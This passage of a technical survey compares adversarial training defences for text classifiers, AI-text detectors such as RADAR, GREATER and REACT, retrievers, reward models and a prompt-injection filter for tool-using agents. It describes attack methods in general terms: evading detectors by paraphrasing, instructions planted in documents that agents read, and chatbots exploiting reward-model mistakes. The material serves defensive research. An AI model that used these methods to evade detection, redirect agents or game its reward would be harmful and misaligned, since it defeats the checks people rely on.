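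| ATINTER | 92.0% | 24.0% | 34.2% | 94.7% | 73.0% | 87.3% |

ATINTER worked best against the attack that supplied its training data and barely helped against BAE on SST-2. BAE's replacements are probably harder for a rewriter to detect than TextFooler's awkward synonyms because BERT selects them to fit the sentence. The adversarial training in this comparison was unusually weak. It added about one point against TextFooler, whereas training on CLARE's edits cut CLARE's success rate by 18 points.

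A developer has to retrain each classifier separately, but one rewriter can protect several. ATINTER, trained to protect a BERT classifier, raised RoBERTa's accuracy against TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1% with no further training. This is useful when the classifier is available only through someone else's online service.

A retrained classifier runs at its usual speed, but a rewriter has to process every text, including the clean ones. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD. Training a RoBERTa classifier with SSMBA took five times as long, which added roughly 38 GPU-hours. At the 73-millisecond difference between ATINTER and SHIELD, a rewriter would use the same extra time after about 1.9 million texts, though the two experiments used different models and perhaps different hardware. Larger rewriters protect better but need more computation. On SST-2, the average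 figure across five attacks rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter T5 to 45.9% with a three-billion-parameter one, which is more than 25 times the size of the BERT classifier it protects.

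## Experiments with generators trained against the classifier

A search such as CLARE's starts over on every text and runs the classifier on one candidate after another. An adversarial generator is trained once, learning from the classifier's mistakes, and can then edit each new text in a single pass. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, compared speeds on short Yelp reviews. Their trained generator took 0.03 seconds per review, and TextFooler took one second. Making one edited copy of each of their 407,298 training reviews would therefore take 3.4 hours with the generator and 113 hours with TextFooler, not counting the time to train the generator.

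### Why choosing a word blocks the gradient

Training a generator means adjusting its parameters φ so that its edits raise the classifier's loss. The generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. After a slight change in φ, it usually picks the same word, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. Occasionally it picks a different word and the loss jumps. In neither case can the gradient be used to determine which direction to adjust φ.

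Suppose a generator is rewriting "the food was not good at all" and gives "good", "fine" and "bad" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the fifth position. One way to pick at random in those proportions is to draw a number g_k for each word from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, add it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and take the word with the largest total. The Gumbel-softmax method keeps the totals but replaces the pick with smooth weights:

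```
w_k = exp( (log p_k + g_k) / τ )  /  Σ_j exp( (log p_j + g_j) / τ )
```

If the draws are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, "fine" has the largest total. When the temperature τ is 1, the weights are 0.34, 0.63 and 0.03. When τ is 0.1, "fine" gets 0.998 and "good" gets 0.002. The classifier receives the weighted average of the three word vectors, which at the lower temperature is almost exactly the vector for "fine". The weights vary smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass from the classifier back into the generator.

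A high temperature gives the classifier blends of words that no real text contains, but a very low one makes the gradient erratic. Xu and colleagues tried several values and got the best results with 0.1. A "straight-through" version gives the classifier only the word with the largest weight and uses the smooth weights just to calculate the gradient, so the gradient doesn't quite match the text the classifier received.

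Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs no gradient from the classifier. The generator writes a complete text, the classifier returns a score R, and the update makes that text more likely if the score is above average and less likely if it is below. This works because of an identity:

```
∇_φ E[ R(x') ]  =  E[ R(x') · ∇_φ log q_φ(x'|x) ]
```

The right-hand side involves only sampled texts, their scores and the generator's own probabilities, so the generator can be trained against a classifier that is available only through someone else's online service. The drawback is that each text gets only one score. If a single word in a 200-word rewrite causes the misclassification, it gets the same credit as the 199 that made no difference, and training needs many samples to separate their effects.

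### A generator for Yelp reviews

Xu and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to connect three networks. The generator is an autoencoder, which reads a review and writes it out again word by word. Its output goes to two copies of a trained sentiment classifier, one frozen and one that continues to learn. In an attacking step, only the generator changes, and it minimises

```
L = λ1 · [ λ2 · L_rebuild + (1 − λ2) · L_meaning ]  +  (1 − λ1) · L_attack

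L_rebuild = − log q(x|x)
L_attack  = log p( y | x' ),  as computed by the frozen classifier
```

The rebuilding loss is small when the generator reproduces the review word for word. The attack loss falls as the frozen classifier gives the correct label y a lower probability. L_meaning compares the average word vectors of the two texts by the cosine of the angle between them. (The printed formula minimises the cosine itself, which would reward dissimilar texts, so a minus sign has probably gone missing.)

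Training takes one attacking step for every two defending steps. In a defending step, the second classifier learns from both the original and the edited reviews, all with their original labels. Defending steps also update the generator, but to reduce the second classifier's loss instead of the attack loss. The generator is therefore trained to fool only the frozen copy, so training does not search for any new weaknesses the second classifier develops. This is milder than the generator game, in which the opponent is always the current classifier.

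### Edits that change the sentiment

After edits by the first version of the generator, the frozen classifier still labelled 99.8% of positive reviews correctly but only 28.4% of negative ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that adding positive words to every review was easier than attacking in both directions. They then computed the attack loss separately for each class and minimised only the larger loss, so that training focused on whichever class the generator was attacking less well. With this change, the classifier's accuracy was 72.3% on positive reviews and 78.8% on negative ones.

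Balancing the attack did not help preserve labels. The results below come from two annotators who judged a small sample of each generator's edited reviews. BLEU here measures the overlap between the edited review and the original.

| Generator | Original sentiment kept | Sentiment reversed | Annotators could not tell | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced across classes | 12% | 8% | 80% | 65.9 |
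| Label smoothing | 46% | 10% | 44% | 80.3 |
| Label smoothing, counter-fitted vectors | 64% | 8% | 28% | 79.9 |
| Label smoothing, counter-fitted vectors, copying | 68% | 2% | 30% | 85.7 |

Label smoothing made the biggest difference. Without it, the generator does best when the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the surest way to get that result is to actually reverse the review's sentiment. With smoothing, the target might be 60% for the wrong label and 40% for the right one, so an edit only has to move the review just past the classifier's decision boundary. Smoothing also kept the two directions of attack fairly even, and adding the balanced loss helped little.

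Counter-fitted vectors are word vectors adjusted using a thesaurus so that opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" no longer lie close together. The copying mechanism lets the generator rewrite only the words that get the most attention from a classifier, and copies the rest from the original.

Crowd workers later compared the final generator with TextFooler and HotFlip, an attack that uses the classifier's gradient to choose replacement words. They judged 50 successful edits from each method at each of two attack strengths. They rated TextFooler's edits the most natural and the closest in meaning to the originals, but the generator's edits the best at keeping the sentiment.

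### The hardened classifier

To test the defence, Xu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary retraining on HotFlip's or TextFooler's edits, using one edited copy of each training review. All four rows of the table give the accuracy of a small recurrent network. TYC is another attack that replaces vulnerable words one at a time.

| Classifier | Unedited reviews | After TYC | After HotFlip | After TextFooler | After the generator |
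|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Trained on HotFlip edits | 96.6% | 69.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| Trained on TextFooler edits | 96.9% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Trained with the generator | 97.2% | 76.0% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

The classifier trained with the generator scored highest in every column, but its gains were uneven. It recovered all of the accuracy lost to HotFlip and 70% of that lost to the generator, compared with only 13% of that lost to TextFooler and 3% to TYC. Xu and colleagues kept all the attacks weak enough to leave the original classifier at roughly 75% accuracy, so that the edited reviews would remain readable. The table therefore doesn't show the effect of TextFooler at full strength.

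How much these figures mean depends on whether the attacks were generated anew against the augmented classifiers. Xu and colleagues write that they attacked these classifiers at test time, which suggests that they were, but they never say so explicitly. The HotFlip results also suggest it. A classifier trained on HotFlip's edits scored 14 points below the original against HotFlip. That would be strange if the test reviews had been edited to fool the original classifier, since the augmented one had seen many similar edits in training, whereas a new search could have found new weak points.

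The 97.1% accuracy against HotFlip is harder to explain, because a fresh attack that lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points has practically failed. Training may have made the classifier's gradient a poor guide to harmful words without removing the errors themselves. TextFooler's result fits this explanation, since it uses no gradient and still brought accuracy down to 76.5%. But TYC also relies on access to the classifier's internals, and it did nearly as much damage after the training as before.

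Xu and colleagues attribute the harm from HotFlip's edits to the edits' poor quality. In one negative review, HotFlip replaced "hard" with "ginko". This removed evidence of the diner's opinion and added a meaningless word, but left the label unchanged.

The copying mechanism improved the attack, but in preliminary tests the classifier became more robust when the generator was trained without it. The last row therefore uses the version without copying, whose edits kept the original sentiment 64% of the time. Copying may have given the classifier too little variety because it confines the changes to a few words. Clean accuracy rose slightly, even though annotators would not have confirmed the labels on over a third of the edited reviews used to train the classifier.

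The comparison leaves out alternatives that need less compute, namely training the classifier on random edits or on the output of the same autoencoder without the attack loss. The generator also supplied new edits throughout training, while the HotFlip and TextFooler edits were fixed in advance. The last row's advantage may come from the constant supply of new edits as much as from the adversarial reward.

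### Tuning a masked language model for each text

*A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) applies the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax to a masked language model. For each input text, the method, DILMA, starts from the pretrained model and takes a few gradient steps to make its output more likely to be misclassified. One part of the loss rewards errors by a substitute classifier. The other part is smallest when the output is one edit away from the input. It uses a network trained to estimate edit distance, because the exact distance is a count and has no gradient.

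This design separates the effect of the adversarial tuning from that of the language model. On SST-2, a RoBERTa classifier had 94% accuracy on unedited film sentences and 72% on texts sampled from the untuned language model. With tuning and the distance term, its accuracy fell to 53%. The tuning used only the substitute, a small recurrent network trained on half the data, so these edits were all transferred from that network to RoBERTa.

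Some of the classifier's apparent errors may be correct, because the edits can change a sentence's sentiment. In one of the published samples, "flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy", which a classifier could arguably be right to call positive. When crowd workers labelled 200 edited sentences, their majority label matched the original for about 70% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was similar for the four other attacks tested.

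Fursov and colleagues then retrained the classifier on 5,000 edited texts and attacked it again. They score each successful attack as one divided by the word error rate, treated as a count of edits, and average over all texts. On SST-2, retraining reduced DILMA's score by only 17%, from 0.208 to 0.172, while the score of PWWS, a synonym attack, fell by 56%. They present this as evidence that DILMA is hard to defend against. The small drop would also be expected if many of DILMA's edits had changed the correct label, since training on contradictory labels would not remove those apparent errors. On news headlines, however, DILMA's score fell by 82%, from an already low 0.022 to 0.004.

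### RADAR and paraphrased machine text

Recent work on adversarial generators has concentrated on detectors, classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. This task largely avoids the problem of label preservation, because a machine-written text remains machine-written after another program rephrases it. The generator can therefore change the text freely. Success on this task is weaker evidence about sentiment or toxicity classification, where a strong generator tends to find edits that change the correct label.

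Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, train a paraphraser and a detector against each other. They took 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue the opening of each one, which gave them pairs of human and machine text. The loop then has four steps:

1. The paraphraser, which starts as the T5 model, rewrites machine-written texts.
2. The detector, which starts as RoBERTa, scores each rewrite by the probability that a human wrote it.
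3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far a single round of updates can profit from raising any text's probability.
4. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites. Machine text outnumbers human text two to one, so each machine text counts for half.

The loop repeats until the detector stops improving on held-out text. The reward has no term for preserving meaning, but the rewrites apparently did not degenerate. On a standard question-paraphrasing test, the trained paraphrasers did better than the T5 model they started from.

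The table shows AUROC scores averaged over eight language models and four collections of text. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5. Log rank and entropy measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and DetectGPT checks whether small rewrites make the text less probable.

| Detector | Original machine text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
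|---|---|---|---|
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

RADAR's average score did not drop on text rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was not used in training, while the scores of the detectors that had done best on original text fell sharply. The tradeoff was slightly worse performance on original text. Hu and colleagues found that this loss was partly due to the settings. For one language model, giving machine text a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 raised RADAR's score from 0.906 to 0.937 on original text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites.

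None of the other detectors in the table was trained on paraphrases. OpenAI's detector was trained on the output of GPT-2, an older model, while RADAR was trained on text from the same model whose output it had to detect. A RoBERTa detector trained on a fixed set of GPT-3.5-Turbo or T5 rewrites would have been a fairer comparison. Without one, the table cannot show how much training the two networks against each other contributed. Training used two V100 graphics processors, which were modest hardware in 2023.

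### GREATER and its static control

The control missing from RADAR's table appears in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. Their system, GREATER, goes back to replacing single tokens, and its adversary assumes access only to the detector's output:

1. A scoring network estimates how much each token matters, based on the internal representations of a separate surrogate detector.
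2. For the most important tokens, the program shifts the word vectors in the direction that most changes the surrogate's output. A language model turns each shifted vector into candidate words, and the program keeps those with the same part of speech as the original.
3. The program replaces tokens one at a time, most important first, and queries the real detector after each replacement until the detector makes a mistake.
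4. It then tries to restore each original token, and leaves it restored if the detector is still fooled.

GREATER largely avoids the gradient problem by training a scoring network to choose where to edit and using a search to choose the words. The scoring network's loss gives 95% of its weight to matching the size of the surrogate's gradient at each token and only 5% to misleading the detector. The detector trains on the original and edited texts, and it updates in the same training step as the scoring network. The full adversary fooled an undefended detector 96.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% when it edited randomly chosen tokens.

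Li and colleagues tested the defence against sixteen kinds of attack, one of them in two versions. They compared it with other defences, including CERT-ED and RanMASK, which train the classifier on texts with words randomly deleted or masked. All the defences in the table use XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Attack | No defence | Random deletion (CERT-ED) | Random masking (RanMASK) | RADAR | GREATER |
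|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 32.1% | 40.2% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Lookalike characters, hidden symbols, changed capitals | 34.7% | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| TextFooler | 72.3% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| A2T | 45.5% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| GREATER's own adversary | 96.6% | 62.2% | 63.6% | 71.0% | 46.1% |
| Average over all 17 tests | 45.2% | 15.7% | 18.9% | 18.6% | 5.5% |

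GREATER had the lowest average attack success rate. The search-based attacks were evidently run anew against each defence, because their query counts differ between defences. Random deletion did well for such a simple method, achieving 74% of GREATER's reduction in the average and coming within about one point of GREATER against A2T. It also beat RADAR on average, although RADAR was better against paraphrasing, the attack it had trained on. GREATER's own adversary still succeeded almost half the time against the detector that had trained with it.

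The paper's headline claim is that GREATER improves on the best earlier method, OUTFOX, by 0.67 points, but this compares GREATER's average over all 17 tests with OUTFOX's average over 11. OUTFOX has fewer results because it uses a closed language model, which the searching attacks could not target. On the 11 shared tests, GREATER averaged 1.8% and OUTFOX 6.2%.

To isolate the effect of updating the adversary, Li and colleagues trained the same detector on a fixed set of adversarial texts and measured the success of paraphrasing attacks after each of six passes through the data.

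| Passes through the data | Fixed adversarial texts | Adversary updates with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 34.1% | 3.5% |

With fixed texts, the final figure is no better than the 32.1% for random deletion. Learned edits therefore had no advantage over random ones against paraphrasing until the adversary could respond to the detector. The adversary never paraphrases during training; it replaces tokens, while the paraphraser reorders and merges sentences. The size of the advantage varies with the network. With RoBERTa's base version, paraphrasing succeeded against 26.8% of texts after training with random deletion and 15.3% after training with GREATER. With the larger of two ALBERT models, the figures were 45.5% and 43.4%.

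Li and colleagues describe the computation required as substantial. They used four A100 graphics processors for a detector with 279 million parameters and 8,000 training texts. Raising the adversary's query limit per text from the smallest setting to the largest lowered the success rate of paraphrasing against the detector from 10.8% to 3.5%, but each query adds to the training time.

### REACT and small training sets

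The GREATER results above show attack success rates without clean accuracy, so a detector that labels everything "machine" could look good on them. Adversarial training pushes detectors toward doing this by adding more and more machine-labelled texts. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) reports clean accuracy for RADAR, GREATER and its own system, REACT, when labelled examples (or "shots") are scarce. The next table shows each detector's mean accuracy across four datasets. All four detectors start from the same RoBERTa model.

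| Detector | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots | 256 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 82.3% | 86.3% | 90.2% | 94.9% |
| RADAR | 76.8% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| GREATER | 71.7% | 88.3% | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| REACT | 90.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 96.4% |

With 32 shots, GREATER was over ten points worse than ordinary training. On the hardest dataset, its accuracy was 53.9% and its F1 score was 65.9. If half the texts were machine-written, a detector that labeled every text machine-written would get 50% and 66.7, so GREATER had learned to do little more than that. With 256 shots, GREATER was slightly better than ordinary training.

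REACT rewrites texts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, without training it further. For each training text, a surrogate detector searches a pool for the texts it scores as most human-like and most machine-like. REACT adds the first to the prompt as an example to imitate and the second as an example to avoid, and the language model rewrites the training text. The real detector labels the rewrite, and the surrogate is trained to predict that label. The rewrite then joins the pool, so later prompts can contain more convincing examples.

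The detector learns to label every rewrite as machine-written, including rewrites of human texts. Since this adds many texts with the machine label, the rewrites carry less weight in the loss than the originals. A second loss pulls the detector's internal representations of a machine text and its rewrite together and pushes those of a human text and its rewrite apart, which gives the detector more to learn from each example.

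Duan and colleagues attacked the detectors with small modifications, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and prompts that ask a language model to make the text sound human. The prompting attack closely resembles REACT's own training rewrites, so it is a weaker test of unseen attacks than the other three. Attacks on REACT succeeded 10.0% of the time on average. REACT had the lowest average success rate in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and training-set size, and beat the best rival in each by a mean of 3.7 points. Duan and colleagues left out detectors with a clean accuracy of 75% or less, to avoid crediting a detector for calling everything machine-written.

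They don't report how much compute training takes, except that the loop makes one detector query per rewrite. The loop also has to run a three-billion-parameter model on every training text in every pass, which is practical with 32 or 256 texts but would be slow with the hundreds of thousands that Xu and colleagues used.

### Generators that settle on one kind of edit

Training on a single kind of edit mostly protects against that kind. In the GREATER tests, a detector trained on character and formatting edits let through 4.6% of such attacks but 54.7% of paraphrases. One trained on paraphrases let through 6.3% of paraphrases but 32.3% of character and formatting edits. A classifier trained against a generator that produces only one kind of edit would be similarly vulnerable to other kinds.

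The generator's expected reward is an average over its possible edits, weighted by their probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability goes to the best edit. If one edit scores 3.0 and another 2.9, the second is nearly as useful for training the classifier, but a generator trained to the optimum would never produce it.

Hu and colleagues counter this with an entropy bonus, which rewards the paraphraser for spreading its probability over many outputs. In the example with two edits, a standard entropy bonus with a weight of 1 gives probabilities of 52% and 48%. At a weight of 0.01, the better edit gets more than 99.99%, so the weight has to suit the scale of the scores. RADAR uses 0.01, but with rescaled scores and a slightly different formula, so these percentages don't apply to it. Its paraphraser may still have been too predictable. RADAR's detector scored 0.922 on the paraphraser's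 rewrites, higher than on unrewritten machine text, which suggests that the rewrites had recognisable patterns.

Penalties meant for other purposes can also preserve variety. Fursov and colleagues measured variety as the number of different word pairs in the edited texts relative to their length. On news headlines, tuning the generator against the classifier reduced this ratio from 0.69 to 0.63, and adding the edit-distance term brought it back to 0.69. On their other three datasets, the edited texts were at least as varied as the originals with or without this term.

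Training the classifier alongside the generator is enough to produce some variety in the edits, because an edit that no longer fools the classifier stops earning a reward. This effect is present in RADAR and GREATER but mostly absent from the generator for Yelp reviews, whose target stays frozen. REACT depends on it heavily because, at any given time, its prompt contains the same two examples for every text, so its style can change only when a new rewrite replaces one of them. When Duan and colleagues instead gave the language model four pairs of examples that didn't depend on the detector's responses, the results were erratic. On one dataset, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against the detector trained with 128 shots and nearly 70% against the one trained with 64.

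## Comparisons of training perturbations under one protocol

Systems such as RADAR and GREATER differ in their training texts, loss functions and edits, so ranking them can't show which edits work best. A few studies keep the model and data fixed and change only the perturbation. In the broadest of them, Tamber and colleagues train three models that score texts instead of labelling them. A retriever (110 million parameters) finds passages that match a query, a reranker (600 million) sorts the retrieved passages, and a reward model (three billion) grades chatbot answers. Most of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad answer until it outscores a good one.

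### Six kinds of perturbation

Tamber and colleagues study six ways to change a text:

- Rudimentary manipulations insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps, as in HotFlip, replace a token with one that the model's gradient predicts will raise the score.
- Masked-language-model swaps replace a word with one that fits the context. The study uses these only in tests.
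- Embedding-space changes shift the token vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. The result need not match any real text.
- Content injection leaves the original words alone and adds new ones, either an unrelated sentence or the search query itself.
- Paraphrases come from Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model, and the study uses them only in training.

Each method adds a term to the ordinary ranking loss L:

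```
Rudimentary, gradient-guided, sentence injection:   L(x) + w · max(0, s(x') − s(x))²
Paraphrases:                                        L(x) + w · (s(x') − s(x))²
Embedding-space changes:                            L(x) + L(x + δ),   ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

Here s(x) is the model's score for text x, and w and ε set the strength of the training. If a passage scores 0.30 and its edited copy scores 0.35, the first penalty and the paraphrase penalty are both 0.0025w. If the copy scores 0.20, the paraphrase penalty is 0.01w but the first penalty is zero. The first penalty therefore allows the model to give a lower score to a text that an edit has damaged, which avoids much of the label-preservation problem. The query-injection penalty applies when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores a relevant one.

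Each edited copy used in training is a single step away from the original. Tamber and colleagues mention no search over candidates for the rudimentary edits, so these are presumably random. If so, comparing rudimentary with gradient-guided training directly compares random edits with edits aimed at the model.

### Random and gradient-guided edits

The table shows the average number of edits an attack needed, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Tamber and colleagues tried three strengths of each kind of training, and these results are for the middle strength, which they chose for its low loss on unedited text.

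| Training | Reranker, rudimentary attack | Reranker, gradient attack | Reranker, masked-model attack | Reward model, rudimentary attack | Reward model, gradient attack | Reward model, masked-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 98 | 94 | 49 |
| Rudimentary edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 256 | 176 | 71 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 226 | 258 | 76 |
| Embedding-space changes | 168 | 76 | 91 | 148 | 123 | 66 |
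| Content injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 163 | 142 | 74 |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 128 | 118 | 61 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 276 | 272 | 83 |

Rudimentary and gradient-guided training each worked best against the matching attack, but both also helped against the other two. They were about equally good against masked-model swaps, which neither included. On the retriever, rudimentary training did better than gradient-guided training against all three attacks. Even the gradient attack needed more edits after rudimentary training (20) than after gradient-guided training (18) or ordinary training (16).

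The results for the reward model were different with stronger training. At the highest strength, both methods raised the number of rudimentary edits needed to just over 400, but gradient-guided training was much better against the gradient attack (382 edits, compared with 281) and also better against masked-model swaps (140, compared with 106). Aiming the edits at the model therefore clearly helped at this strength, although a single untargeted edit per text provided much of the protection.

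Few of these models are hard to fool in absolute terms. Masked-model swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the reward model with combined training. To illustrate the attacks, Tamber and colleagues edited a passage about trees until the retriever ranked it first for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. This took 407 rudimentary edits, 40 gradient-guided swaps or 113 masked-model swaps. The masked-model swaps turned part of the passage into nonsense about coffee, so some successful swaps may work by bringing a passage closer to the query's subject, a change that a good retriever should not ignore completely.

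The measured benefit also depends on how many candidates the attack can score. In one test of the retriever, an attack that could score up to 8,192 candidates per text succeeded 72.2% of the time after ordinary training and 9.3% after strong rudimentary training, a difference of 63 percentage points. When the limit was sixteen times higher, the success rates were 99.7% and 78.0%, a difference of 22 points.

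### Paraphrases and injected text

Paraphrase training barely helped the retriever and slightly reduced the reranker's resistance to rudimentary and gradient attacks. Increasing the strength of the paraphrase training didn't fix this. At the highest setting, the reranker failed after 103 rudimentary edits, compared with 122 after ordinary training.

Tamber and colleagues do not test why. One likely reason is that Gemma's paraphrases are fluent and keep the meaning, whereas the attacks eventually fill a passage with misspellings or stray words. The paraphrases are also not chosen to raise the score, so the model may learn nothing new from many of them. None of the test attacks uses paraphrasing, so the study does not show whether paraphrase training protects against paraphrases, as it did for RADAR.

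The next table gives success rates for content injection. Sentence injection succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or a good answer raises its score by any amount. Query injection succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first after the attacker inserts the query into it.

| Training | Sentence, retriever | Sentence, reranker | Sentence, reward model | Query, retriever | Query, reranker |
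|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% | 4.31% | 3.08% |
| Rudimentary edits | 29.5% | 23.0% | 1.79% | 3.48% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% | 3.74% | 2.96% |
| Embedding-space changes | 28.2% | 20.1% | 1.99% | 3.99% | 3.29% |
| Content injection | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% | 1.70% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 29.6% | 21.1% | 2.23% | 3.88% | 2.57% |
| Combined | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% | 1.28% | 0.03% |

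Training on swaps barely affected these rates, and on the reranker it made sentence injection slightly more successful. This is probably because swap training teaches a model to discount damaged text, whereas an injected sentence is undamaged and may be an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia. To resist injection, a model has to detect that a sentence doesn't belong in the text, and only injection training includes examples of that.

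Injection training nearly eliminated the reranker's and the reward model's vulnerability to injected sentences. The test sentences were new but came from the same sources as the training sentences, so the figures don't measure how well this protection extends to other kinds of inserted text. Injection training protected less consistently against swaps. It made the reward model more resistant to them than embedding-space training did, but made the reranker less resistant than ordinary training did.

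### Combined training

The combined method applies embedding-space changes to every token and gives each text one further perturbation, picked at random from rudimentary edits, gradient-guided swaps and injection. It was usually the best or close to it, even against attacks for which a specialised method existed. The main exception in the swap tests was the gradient attack on the reranker, which needed 151 edits after combined training and 178 after gradient-guided training.

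This breadth did little or no harm to performance on unedited text. The retriever's average benchmark score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward model's fell from 63.3 to 62.9.

Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models on inputs they had not designed, by using the models to train chatbots. This training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They trained two copies of a chatbot with eight billion parameters, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that had received combined training. With the stronger of two penalties for drifting from the chatbot's starting point, an AI judge preferred the second chatbot's answers in 46.1% of comparisons and the first's in 39.9%. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The second chatbot also tended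 to drift less in training. These gains are modest, and the test doesn't show which perturbation produced them.

### Changed vectors and rewritten text

Embedding-space training was weaker than swap training against swaps, but it avoids the search for words. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares a related method with training on paraphrases. Its classifier protects AI agents, programs that use tools such as email and banking services on a user's behalf. An attacker can plant instructions in a document that an agent will read, so the classifier labels each sentence as benign or malicious and removes the malicious ones before the agent sees them.

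A fixed encoder turns each sentence into two vectors. One represents the sentence alone, and the other is the change in the encoding of the whole document, together with the user's request, when the sentence is present. A small network then assigns the label. Both kinds of adversarial training start from the same trained network, run for three passes through the data, and minimise

```
α · (loss on perturbed examples)  +  (1 − α) · (loss on original examples)
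```

Feature-space training shifts each malicious sentence's vectors within a small range to make the current network miss it, and recomputes the shifts throughout training. For paraphrase training, a language model rewrites each malicious passage up to 21 times before training begins, without feedback from the classifier.

The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on two collections of tasks, with longer and more complex tasks in the second. "Tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completes when not under attack. "Attacks" is the success rate of adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the defended agent.

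| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Classifier, ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Feature-space, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Feature-space, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
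| Feature-space, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

At α = 0.01, the two methods are nearly equal. At higher values, paraphrase training makes the classifier flag far more inputs, and at 0.1 the agent can't complete any AgentDyn tasks. The same α can therefore produce training of different strength. Liu and colleagues compare the methods by the tradeoff between completed tasks and successful attacks, and find that paraphrases typically preserve slightly more usefulness at a given level of security.

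The classifier with ordinary training let through none of the fixed attacks on AgentDojo and 3.5% of those on AgentDyn. At α = 0.01, the AgentDyn figure was 1.9% with feature-space training and 1.5% with paraphrases. These rates are so low that it is hard to compare the two methods using fixed attacks. The adaptive attacks are more informative, but they allow only six rounds of revision, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

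The row for ordinary training is also an imperfect control, because that classifier did not get the three extra passes. With α at 0.001, where the perturbed examples have almost no weight, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 36.7% to about 27%, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. Some of the loss of usefulness may therefore come from the extra training or from variation between runs.

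Paraphrase training was much more useful for Liu and colleagues than for Tamber and colleagues. The match between training and test probably matters, since Liu and colleagues paraphrased the malicious text itself and their adaptive attacks also reworded it. They did not train a version on random word edits, so the experiment can't show whether either method beats training on such edits.

Embedding-space training gave uneven results in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Abouzaid and colleagues trained the language model LLaMa3 8B on four question-answering and fact-checking datasets, with and without FreeLB, which perturbs word vectors in several small steps. They then tested it on text altered with misspellings and synonyms. FreeLB raised accuracy on attacked text from 24.5% to 67.3% on FEVER and from 40.6% to 65.0%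 on Social IQA, but lowered it from 48.0% to 22.1% on CommonsenseQA and from 51.0% to 43.8% on HotpotQA. They attribute this to the mismatch between continuous changes in training and word or character edits in the test. The HotpotQA figures need caution because the undefended model scored higher on attacked text (51.0%) than on clean text (44.0%).

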